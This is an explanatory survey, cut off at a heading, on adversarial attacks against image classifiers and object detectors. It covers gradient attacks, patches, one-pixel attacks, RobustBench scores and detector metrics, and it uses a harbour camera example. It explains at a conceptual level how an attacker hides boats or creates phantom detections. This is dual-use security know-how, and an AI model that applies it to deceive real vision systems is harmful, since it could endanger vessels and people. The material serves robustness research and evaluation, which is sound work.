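# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers and attacks on object detectors in real scenes

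## Image classifiers, object detectors and the attacks on them

Adversarial attacks on computer vision are deliberate changes to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that cause a machine-learning model to give a wrong answer. A large literature on them has developed since the mid-2010s, much of it on small images that each carry a single label. The software used with cameras on cars, on boats and in ports has to find every relevant object in a wide and changing scene. It usually passes the result to other programs, which follow objects from frame to frame (tracking) and combine the camera data with radar and other inputs before determining what is present (sensor fusion). How far results on small labelled images apply to a camera on a car or boat depends on how the two kinds of model produce their outputs and on what the experimenter counted as success.

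### What each model returns

An image classifier gives one label to a whole image, whatever the image contains. It computes a score for every class in a fixed list (cat, truck, ship and so on) and outputs the class with the highest score. Given a photograph of a harbour with forty boats, it outputs "ship" without indicating where any of the boats are.

An object detector returns a list of detections, each with a box, a class and a confidence score. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the correct answer for an image as a table with one row per object, with four numbers for the box and one for the class. The number of rows varies from image to image, so a detector can get the number of objects wrong as well as their classes and locations.

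Object detectors developed from image classifiers. Early detectors ran a classifier at many positions and sizes across the image, or used a separate procedure to propose some 2,000 promising regions and then classified each one. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced this with a single network that outputs all boxes and class scores in one pass, and it began the YOLO family of detectors. Researchers call such models one-stage detectors. Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the best-known example, still propose regions and then classify them. YOLO also started from a classifier. Redmon and colleagues first trained 20 of the network's layers to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and then converted the network to detection. This shared basis is one reason to expect detectors to have at least some of the weaknesses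 of classifiers.

### A frame's path through a detector

Suppose a camera delivers a video frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The default settings documented by Ultralytics, a company that publishes several widely used YOLO versions, illustrate the next steps.

The software first shrinks the frame to fit a 640 by 640 pixel square and pads the edges where necessary. Here that divides every length by three, so a distant boat 30 pixels across becomes 10 pixels across, and any pattern on its hull shrinks with it. For large frames, an operator can have the software cut the picture into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each, which keeps small objects at a usable size but takes more computation.

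The network then produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. According to Ultralytics, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 each output 8,400 candidates at this input size, and each candidate has four coordinates and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, that makes 672,000 scores per frame.

It is tempting to read such a score as the probability that the object is there. In the original YOLO it was a product of three quantities:

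$$\Pr(\text{Class}\mid\text{Object}) \times \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

The first term is the probability of a particular class, given that the box contains an object, and the middle term is the probability that it contains one. IoU stands for intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Here it measures how well the predicted box is expected to fit the true one. A low score can therefore result from a low object probability, a low class probability or a badly placed box.

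The software then discards every box that scores below the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 by default in Ultralytics. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed objects.

Several surviving boxes usually sit on the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU, then repeats with the rest. The default limit is 0.5. If two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by a fifth of their width, they share 0.8 of a box's area and together cover 1.2, so their IoU is 0.67 and the lower-scoring box is deleted. If the offset is half a width, the IoU is 0.33 and both stay. Because the default procedure compares boxes only within a class, one boat can also end up with two boxes, "ferry" and "motorboat", on top of each other. Some newer detectors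 skip this step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, trained a YOLO model to need no suppression, YOLO26 offers the same as an option, and detectors built on transformers (a network design that came from language processing) generally omit it too.

To hide a boat, an attacker only has to push scores from just above the detection threshold to just below it. But many candidates cover the same boat, and if the attack weakens only the strongest, non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the next strongest, so the detector still reports the boat. The attacker therefore has to keep every candidate over the boat below the threshold. Creating a phantom object requires raising only one candidate above it. Which attack is harder in practice depends on the scene and the model.

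### The perturbation and its cap

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) emphasizes that the change is small and is the most damaging of its size rather than random. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes such attacks as evasion, one of several ways to violate a system's integrity. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a model or its training data, is a different subject.

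"Small" needs a definition, and the usual one is the norm-bounded perturbation. Write $x$ for the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ for the correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, the measure of error that training drives down. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that drives it up as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

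The expression $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the cap on it. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a cap of 8 lets every value move up or down by as many as 8 steps. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so capping it permits a large change in a few places or a slight one in many. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. A value such as $\epsilon = 8$ is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm and the pixel scale are also given. The same formulation applies to detectors, but their loss covers box position and the presence of an object as well as class.

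The number of possible perturbations is enormous, but an attacker who knows the model's parameters can find an effective one using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once, keeps only these directions, and moves every pixel value by the full amount $\epsilon$ in a single step.

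Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to each pixel can fool a network because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The cap on each change stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, but the shift can increase, and a 640-by-640 colour image has 1,228,800 inputs. On their account, deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Random noise under the same cap mostly cancels out, since about as many changes push the sum up as down. A detector that works well on grainy night footage may therefore still fail on an adversarial perturbation no larger than the grain, so testing it with random noise does not show whether it can withstand an attack.

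A single large step is crude, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones and trims the perturbation back inside the cap after each. Experimenters often restart it from several random points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjecture that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better. Still, PGD may not find the worst example that exists. A classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under a stated attack, can therefore fall when someone later tries a stronger attack.

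### Adversarial training and the limits of its promise

Adversarial training uses the same search for defence. In its simplest form, the developer attacks the model during training, adds the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

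The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation in an allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which sets the model's parameters to keep the average loss low under these perturbations. If the loss is small for every perturbation in $S$, by definition none of them fools the model.

A robustness guarantee covers only the changes in $S$, which the developer must specify beforehand. For classifiers, $S$ is nearly always defined by a small cap on pixel changes. A model that resists every change of up to 8 steps per pixel is not guaranteed to resist a sticker that turns a few hundred pixels from white to black, because that sticker lies outside $S$. The model may still resist the sticker, but someone has to test whether it does.

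### Patches, physical attacks and access

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that an attacker has optimised to make a model err. The patch can use any colour, so the attack is limited by the patch's size and position rather than by how much each pixel changes. This suits a person on a quay better than an attack on individual pixels, because that person cannot add eight steps of brightness to chosen pixels in a passing vessel's camera.

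Whether an attack uses a patch is independent of whether it is digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker alters the image file or video frame after the camera has recorded it. In a physical attack, the attacker places or alters an object in the scene, and the camera photographs it. Pasting a patch into stored photographs is a digital attack, even if the experimenter plans to print the patch later. A digital attack on a working vehicle requires access to the data between camera and model, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm. A physical attacker does not need that access, but the attack has to work across different distances, viewing angles and weather, using colours that a printer can produce.

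Many digital attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a printed pattern stays fixed while the scene around it changes. Designers therefore commonly optimise the pattern for its average effect across many simulated changes in lighting and viewpoint, a method Nguyen and colleagues describe under the name expectation over transformation. Some also add terms that favour printable colours and smooth transitions, since a camera may not capture fine noise. The resulting pattern works on average in the simulation, but only a field test can show how closely the simulation resembles a wet road or a harbour at dusk.

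Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of its internals, including gradients. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design without its parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals but can send the model many images and study the boxes and scores it returns. This is feasible against an online service, but much less so against a boat that doesn't show its detections to outsiders. The attacker can instead build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

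Attacks transfer to different degrees. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish transfer to a new image, a new input resolution, a model trained on different data, a model with a different backbone (the layers that extract visual features) and a different detection algorithm. An attack that still works on a model trained on different data may fail against another kind of detector, so a claim that an attack "transfers" is of little use unless it names both models.

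### Three boats, one hidden, one relabelled and one phantom

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it makes the label wrong. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that an attack on a detector can succeed in several ways. A hiding attack ("vanishing" in the paper) makes the detector miss an object, a phantom attack ("fabrication") makes it report one that is not there, and a relabelling attack ("mislabelling") gives an object the wrong class. Rarer attacks shift boxes off their objects, or send so many candidates to the suppression step that the detector slows down.

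An invented example shows how this affects measurement. A harbour camera films a ferry, a sailing boat and a motorboat. Before any attack, the detector returns three correct boxes with confidence scores of 0.91, 0.78 and 0.62. After the attack, the ferry keeps its box, with a score of 0.88. The sailing boat also keeps its box, but the detector now classifies it as a ferry, at 0.70. The best remaining candidate over the motorboat scores 0.19, below the threshold of 0.25, so the detector no longer reports the motorboat. The detector also reports a new motorboat on empty water, at 0.55.

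An evaluator scores this frame by comparing the detector's boxes with the real boats. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is above a set level, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct.

| What the evaluator counts | Result for this frame |
|---|---|
| Recall, class must be right | 1 of 3 boats |
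| Recall, any boat class accepted | 2 of 3 boats |
| False detections, class must be right | 2 of 3 boxes |
| False detections, any boat class accepted | 1 of 3 boxes |
| Attack success: the motorboat has no box | 1 of 1 attempt |
| Attack success: boats with no box at all | 1 of 3 boats |
| Attack success: boats without a correct box | 2 of 3 boats |
| Attack success: no boxes left in the frame | 0 of 1 frame |

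The relabelled sailing boat counts as two errors in the strict count. It is a miss, because no box correctly names it, and a false detection, because the detector reports a ferry that isn't there. Both errors disappear if the evaluator merges all boats into one class. Merging may be reasonable for a vessel that only has to avoid collisions, but wrong for port staff who need to identify arriving boats.

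The attack success rate for the same output ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the definition. Each definition is reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that counts a hiding attack as successful only if every box in the image disappears, which is the definition in the bottom row of the table. "False positive rate" also has two meanings. Winter and colleagues divide false detections by all the boxes that the detector returned, which gives two thirds here. Nguyen and colleagues divide them by the sum of false detections and true negatives, which are the non-objects that the detector correctly left out. True negatives are hard to count in a scene such as an empty stretch of water.

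Lowering the detection threshold to 0.15 brings the motorboat back and raises strict recall to two in three, so the hiding attack fails without any change to the image. It also brings back any other weak false boxes. Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. The evaluator sweeps the threshold from high to low, records precision and recall at each point and averages the precision along the resulting curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is a further average, taken over classes by Winter and colleagues and over several IoU levels by Nguyen and colleagues. AP is useful for comparing detectors, but it counts the motorboat's box at 0.19, which the detector in the harbour discards, so AP may fall only modestly even when a boat has vanished from the operator's screen.

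A classifier given three separate pictures, one of each boat, returns three labels. If two are wrong, the error rate is two thirds. That number is enough because the classifier gives exactly one label per picture, so each wrong label both misses the right answer and adds a wrong one. The classifier cannot report a fourth boat. In a detector, misses and false detections can vary independently, so an attack could leave recall at 100 per cent while adding false detections all over the water.

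The two errors also lead to different behaviour. A hidden motorboat may lead to a collision and a phantom object to a needless change of course, or the tracker and radar may override either error and leave the vessel's behaviour unchanged. The system-level effect of an attack is the change it causes in the behaviour of the whole vehicle or vessel, which a score for a single frame cannot measure.

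## Why so many attacks were built on CIFAR-10's small images

Among collections of single-label pictures, researchers have most often tested attacks on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The photographs fall into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Developers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. A picture from the ship class usually shows one ship filling much of the frame.

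Classifying unaltered CIFAR-10 images is close to a solved problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best accuracy at 99.5 per cent. Defending classifiers against attacks on these images is still far from solved. On RobustBench's public leaderboard, a conventionally trained classifier labels 94.78 per cent of the test images correctly before an attack and 0.0 per cent after it.

### How robustness became one number

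Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore attack the images and count how many the classifier still labels correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a badly tuned attack makes a weak model look strong. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and found it often unclear which proposed defences improved robustness and which only hindered the usual attacks.

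They used the same dataset, cap and attack for every model, and reran the evaluation themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker has white-box access and can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and any wrong label counts as a success.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes and try to increase different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong label. The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the model still labels it correctly after all four. The tester doesn't have to choose a step size, which removes one common way of accidentally overestimating robustness.

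A defence can make a network's gradients misleading, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though the network is as fragile as before. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is included to test such models. Croce and colleagues exclude the most obvious cases: models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run their own optimisation on each image. They also print a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks, since an attacker with less information should not do better. One published defence triggered this warning. Its developers had reported 52.4 per cent robust accuracy, AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.4.

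### The best score in 2026

As of 2 April 2026, the top model on the leaderboard was from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It had an accuracy of 93.68 per cent on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. That is, it classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly when an attacker who knew everything about the model computed a new perturbation for each image, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained for their 2017 paper scores 44.04 per cent on the same test.

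Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and reached a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28 per cent. An attack adapted to that operation then reduced the score to 73.10, and RobustBench ranks the model second. Bunzel still gives the uncorrected 75.28 as the top result. The score of a model built around differential equations fell further, from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent, when someone attacked it with perturbations computed on a related network. A score from a standard attack is therefore provisional until people have tried to break that particular model.

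Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 98 robust models in this ranking average 87.49 per cent on unaltered images, about 12 points below the best conventional model. Part of that gap arises because the robust models use older network designs. Compared with conventional models of the same or a similar design, they are 7.6 points less accurate on average. A camera using a robust model would be less accurate every day, even if it were rarely attacked.

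Researchers still use this test routinely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says AutoAttack is widely considered the most reliable evaluation of its kind and uses the same cap of 8 steps.

### Why small images suited the work

Each CIFAR-10 image has a single label, so measuring an attack doesn't involve the choices about boxes, thresholds and overlaps that complicated the harbour example in the previous section. Researchers have also agreed on a cap for how much an attack can change each pixel. Two groups that report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack have measured the same thing, and can compare their results without rerunning each other's code. Shared models help too. Croce and colleagues made more than 80 robust networks available to download because people had been testing new attacks on the same two defended models,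 and some attacks might already have been overfitted to them. On one of those two models, the best attack beat the runner-up by 0.03 points.

The remaining reason is that attacks on smaller images take less computation because there are fewer input values. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image has width times height times three values in total.

| Image | Input values | Compared with CIFAR-10 |
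|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1 |
| Typical detector input, 640 × 640 | 1,228,800 | 400 times |
| 4K video frame, 3,840 × 2,160 | 24,883,200 | 8,100 times |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so the computation for one pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. An attack needs many passes. For much of their testing, Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of projected gradient descent in place of AutoAttack, which takes more computation and gives results about one point lower. Running those 40 steps on 10,000 test images takes 400,000 gradient computations. With the same network at 640 by 640 pixels, the same test would take about as much computation as 160 million gradient computations at CIFAR-10 size.

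Adversarial training takes even more compute, because the attack runs inside every training step. The usual recipe runs a ten-step attack on each batch of training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes a training step take nine times as much compute as a normal one. Researchers have also adversarially trained object detectors, but there the same multiple applies to much larger images. Even at 32 pixels, reaching the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard now takes a lot of compute. The leading model trained on 300 million CIFAR-10-style images generated by other neural networks, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

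Most groups work at a more modest scale, where they can train a model several times and see whether the result holds. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, which trains against an attack that needs less computation. This training is prone to sudden collapse, in which the model still resists the training attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. The paper's basic method collapsed in about half of its runs, so a group that could do only one run would have had about an even chance of missing the problem. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 survived, with an average accuracy of 50.45 per cent under AutoAttack.

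### One changed pixel

Small images also make some attacks look more powerful than they would be on a large frame. The best-known example is the attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which can change a single pixel by any amount. The attacker needs only the model's class probabilities, not its gradients. A search method called differential evolution keeps 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour. For up to 100 rounds, it combines candidates to produce new ones, which replace the old ones if they are more effective.

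People usually quote success rates of 63.5 to 72.9 per cent on three networks for the one-pixel attack. Those rates come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set prepared for a Kaggle competition, in which many images had already been rotated, clipped, blurred or given bad pixels. In that test, Su and colleagues also included images that the networks had misclassified from the start. On the original test set, using only images that the networks had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded on 22.6, 35.2 and 31.4 per cent. These lower figures are a better guide to what changing one pixel can do, and they are still remarkable given that each image has 1,024 pixels.

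Su and colleagues then tried ImageNet, shrinking each photograph to 227 by 227 pixels, about 50 times the area of a CIFAR-10 image. The attack succeeded on 16.04 per cent of a sample of 150 images. The drop can't be attributed to resolution alone, because several other things changed too. The target was AlexNet, an early network that classified only 57.26 per cent of its images correctly before the attack. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each image has more wrong labels near it. The search was also no longer than before, despite having 50 times as many positions to cover, so a longer search might have found more successful attacks. The experiment shows that changing one pixel can sometimes be enough on a larger image, but not how the success rate falls with size.

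In the ImageNet test, Su and colleagues changed the pixel after shrinking the photograph. An attacker who changes a pixel in a 4K frame does so before the frame is shrunk, and shrinking can weaken or remove the change. Going from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 reduces each six-by-six block of 36 pixels to one. If the software averages the block, even the largest possible change, from 0 to 255, is reduced to about 7 steps, and the average change in the ImageNet attacks, 158 steps per colour, is reduced to 4.4. If the software instead keeps one pixel from each block, the altered pixel has a 1 in 36 chance of getting through at full strength and otherwise disappears. Bilinear resizing without smoothing, a common intermediate method, averages four pixels in each block and ignores the other 32.

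Cutting the frame into tiles at full resolution avoids the loss caused by shrinking it, but the altered pixel is then one of 409,600 in its tile. Editing the frame after it is shrunk also avoids the loss, but requires access to the software between the camera and the model. These pixel counts matter in practice because a red team (testers who play the attacker) tried a one-pixel attack on the camera of an uncrewed boat at Plymouth.

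One-pixel results are weak evidence of how a network will handle other attacks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network vulnerable to the usual perturbations may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

### Small changes to every pixel

If the attacker may change every pixel slightly, a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change. Shrinking the image by averaging blocks of pixels does not weaken such an attack much if the attacker plans for the resizing. For example, raising all 36 pixels in a block by 8 steps also raises their average by 8 steps.

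The previous section gave Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many small changes add up and the total grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, correct that estimate. For a small cap $\epsilon$ on each of $d$ input values, the worst perturbation raises the loss by approximately

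$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Each term measures how strongly the loss reacts to one input value. Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate treated the typical size of these terms as fixed. But developers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, to keep the signal from swelling as it passes through the layers, and this makes the typical term shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Adding up $d$ terms of that size gives

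$$\Delta L \propto \epsilon \, d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon \sqrt{d}$$

Vulnerability should therefore grow with the square root of the number of inputs. A 640 by 640 image has 400 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so it should be 20 times as vulnerable. The factor would be 90 for a full 4K frame, but it stays at 20 if the detector shrinks its frames to 640 by 640.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for networks before training, across almost all the standard designs of the time. In their experiments, the dependence persisted after both conventional and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually vanished as regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) grew stronger. So the effect is a tendency of networks as people commonly train them. Others had attributed the effect to the data, arguing that robust classification gets harder when images can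 vary independently in more dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that neighbouring pixels in real photographs become more alike as resolution rises, so they don't vary independently, and that a sharper picture ought to make the task easier.

Image size is separate from the number of dimensions in which an attacker can perturb the image, though the comparison with one-pixel attacks tends to obscure this. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates the two by keeping images at 224 by 224 pixels and restricting the perturbation to a chosen number of dimensions. A one-pixel attacker can change only three colour values in an image of any size, and a larger image only offers more pixels to choose from.

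In an appendix to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) provide some independent evidence for the square-root rule. They trained conventional networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, at three image sizes, and ran AutoAttack on them with smaller and smaller caps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

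| Cap per colour value | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2/255 | 68.3 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| 1/255 | 27.7 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.0 |

Along the bottom row, success rises almost sixfold between the smallest and the largest images. Doubling the side of an image quadruples $d$ and so doubles $\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker should do equally well with half the cap. The diagonals show something close to this: 68.3 per cent at 32 pixels with a cap of 2, 69.9 at 64 pixels with a cap of 1, and 62.0 at 128 pixels with a cap of 0.5. Lorenz and colleagues were studying something else, and these results cover one dataset and one network design, with no adversarial training. Still, it is hard to conclude from these results that larger images are safer.

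### Which attacks are easy to notice

Lorenz and colleagues asked whether AutoAttack, as RobustBench uses it, resembles an attack that would work in practice. They put a simple screening program in front of the image classifier. The program uses a Fourier transform to measure how much fine and coarse pattern an image contains, then applies a standard statistical classifier to decide whether someone has tampered with the image. They counted an attack as successful only if the image classifier gave the wrong label and the screening program did not detect the tampering.

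On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the unprotected network every time, but the screening program caught every attack. Two older attacks got past the screening program more often: DeepFool 53 per cent of the time, and one by Carlini and Wagner 43 per cent. The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded unnoticed on ImageNet photographs that Lorenz and colleagues had shrunk to three sizes.

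| Attack | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, cap 8/255 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepFool | 53.0 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 48.3 | 46.0 | 41.3 |

The screening program is about as accurate as random guessing on DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attack is unrealistically strong, that it becomes easier to detect as images get larger, and that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to practical applications.

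Their data support a weaker conclusion. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works, whereas AutoAttack's gradient attacks can use the whole allowance. An attack on a network with no adversarial training doesn't need most of an allowance of 8. On the 64-pixel ImageNet photographs, an allowance of 0.5 was enough to fool the network 98 per cent of the time. With that allowance, 54 per cent of AutoAttack's attempts were both successful and undetected, slightly more than DeepFool's. A version of the screening program that also examined the network's internal activity reduced this to 24 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for DeepFool.

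The apparent benefit of higher resolution also disappears if the attacker can choose the cap. On the celebrity photographs, with screening based on the image alone, attacks using the best cap for each image size succeeded unnoticed 37 per cent of the time at 32 pixels, 46 per cent at 64 and 54 per cent at 128. Larger images make a change of a given size easier to notice, but they also let the attacker succeed with a smaller one.

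These attackers also didn't know about the screening program or try to evade it. Su and colleagues mention several studies in which small modifications to existing attacks defeated this sort of detection. The criticism holds only for the cap, since 8/255 is a sensible size for testing models hardened against it but poorly represents how someone would attack an ordinary model.

### The argument over the attacker's rules

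The best argument for small-image research is its record of exposing defences that don't work. Four published defences in the CIFAR-10 ranking have robust accuracies between 0.00 and 1.35 per cent, which is no better in practice than having no defence. Each model labels around 90 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so a buyer could not detect the weakness from its ordinary performance. It is also easier to attribute a failure to the defence when the image is 32 pixels wide and has ten possible labels than when it shows a busy harbour with overlapping boats, half of them too small to make out.

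Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset and find it concerning that nobody has a strong defence even there, because this suggests that protecting much larger models may be impractical. They fitted curves to their training runs to predict how much robustness more computing power would bring. The curves flatten near 90 per cent, which suggests that scale alone would not solve the problem. Even reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

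Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave the fullest early statement of the opposing view in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start the study of small perturbations, was a co-author. Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. Under the standard rules, the attacker is given an image and must return it almost unchanged. They ask which real attackers are in that position. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

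One proposal sorts attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted attacker must make a change that nobody could detect even with the original alongside. Others must only preserve the content, avoid arousing suspicion, or include some required element, and the least restricted can submit anything. Under this proposal, any paper that claims to be about security should name at least one real situation that fits its rules. Someone who wants to get a motorboat past a port camera can choose the boat, repaint it or throw a tarpaulin over it. A guard might notice something odd but has no photograph of the untouched boat to compare it with, so a limit of 8 steps per pixel doesn't match any constraint this attacker faces.

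Croce and colleagues concede much of this. They describe resistance to small perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use. They also point to uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret and better at learning new tasks. The criticism from Gilmer and colleagues does not apply to these uses, since they aimed it only at papers that claim a security purpose.

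A security evaluator needs a model to be robust to small pixel changes if the attacker can edit the image file, or if the developer claims that the model is robust in general. But if no attacker can reach a camera's data, a detector could fail against pixel-level changes and still withstand every object that someone might put in front of it. A bad CIFAR-10 result is therefore strong evidence against a general claim of robustness but weak evidence about resistance to, say, a printed patch. A good result is even weaker evidence about the patch, because the patch changes pixels by more than the test's cap allows.

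Attacks that stay within the cap may still change an image's true label, although Croce and colleagues rely on caps small enough that this should not happen. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model, and estimated that about one in ten no longer fitted its original label. Human accuracy on the attacked images was therefore around 90 per cent, about where the predicted curves flatten. The study was small, but if it is right, the gap between the best model and a person is about 16 points rather than 26, and some of the model's remaining errors are reasonable answers to images whose true label has changed.

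Croce and colleagues listed adversarial patches as candidates for future leaderboards and thought their benchmark's structure should suit tasks other than classification. Extending it to object detection means giving up the single label per image that made CIFAR-10 convenient.

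## Measuring the same robustness on object detectors

A classifier's loss measures one kind of error, the wrong label. An object detector can also put a box in the wrong place, miss an object or report one that isn't there, so its training loss adds separate terms for these errors. An attacker can try to raise one term or all of them. A detector that resists an attack on one term may fail against an attack on another, which makes its robustness hard to express as a single number.

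### The terms of a detector's loss

Winter and colleagues, who work at the French research organisation CEA, divide the loss of a typical modern detector into three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The classification term covers only the candidate boxes that match real objects during training, a set written $O$:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{i \in O} \log \hat{p}_i$$

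Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class. A ferry adds 0.1 to the loss if the detector gives the class "ferry" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

The localisation term compares the position, width and height of each predicted box $\hat{b}$ with those of the true box $b$:

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i \in O} \; \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} s\big(b_{ij} - \hat{b}_{ij}\big), \qquad s(z) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,z^2 & |z| < 1 \\ |z| - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

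The function $s$ grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which stops a few very bad boxes from dominating training.

The objectness term covers all $N$ candidates, including the thousands that lie on empty background:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, o_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1 - o_i)\log(1 - \hat{o}_i) \,\big]$$

The label $o_i$ is 1 if the candidate contains an object and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{o}_i$ is the detector's estimate. An attacker can raise the objectness term by lowering the estimate on a real boat, which hides it, or by raising the estimate on empty water, which creates a false detection. Raising only the classification term may cause the detector to label a sailing boat as a ferry without moving its box.

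SSD, an early one-stage detector used in much of the research on defences, does not separate the terms this way. It treats "background" as one more class, so a "classification attack" on SSD can hide objects and create phantoms as well as change labels.

### Conflicts between the terms

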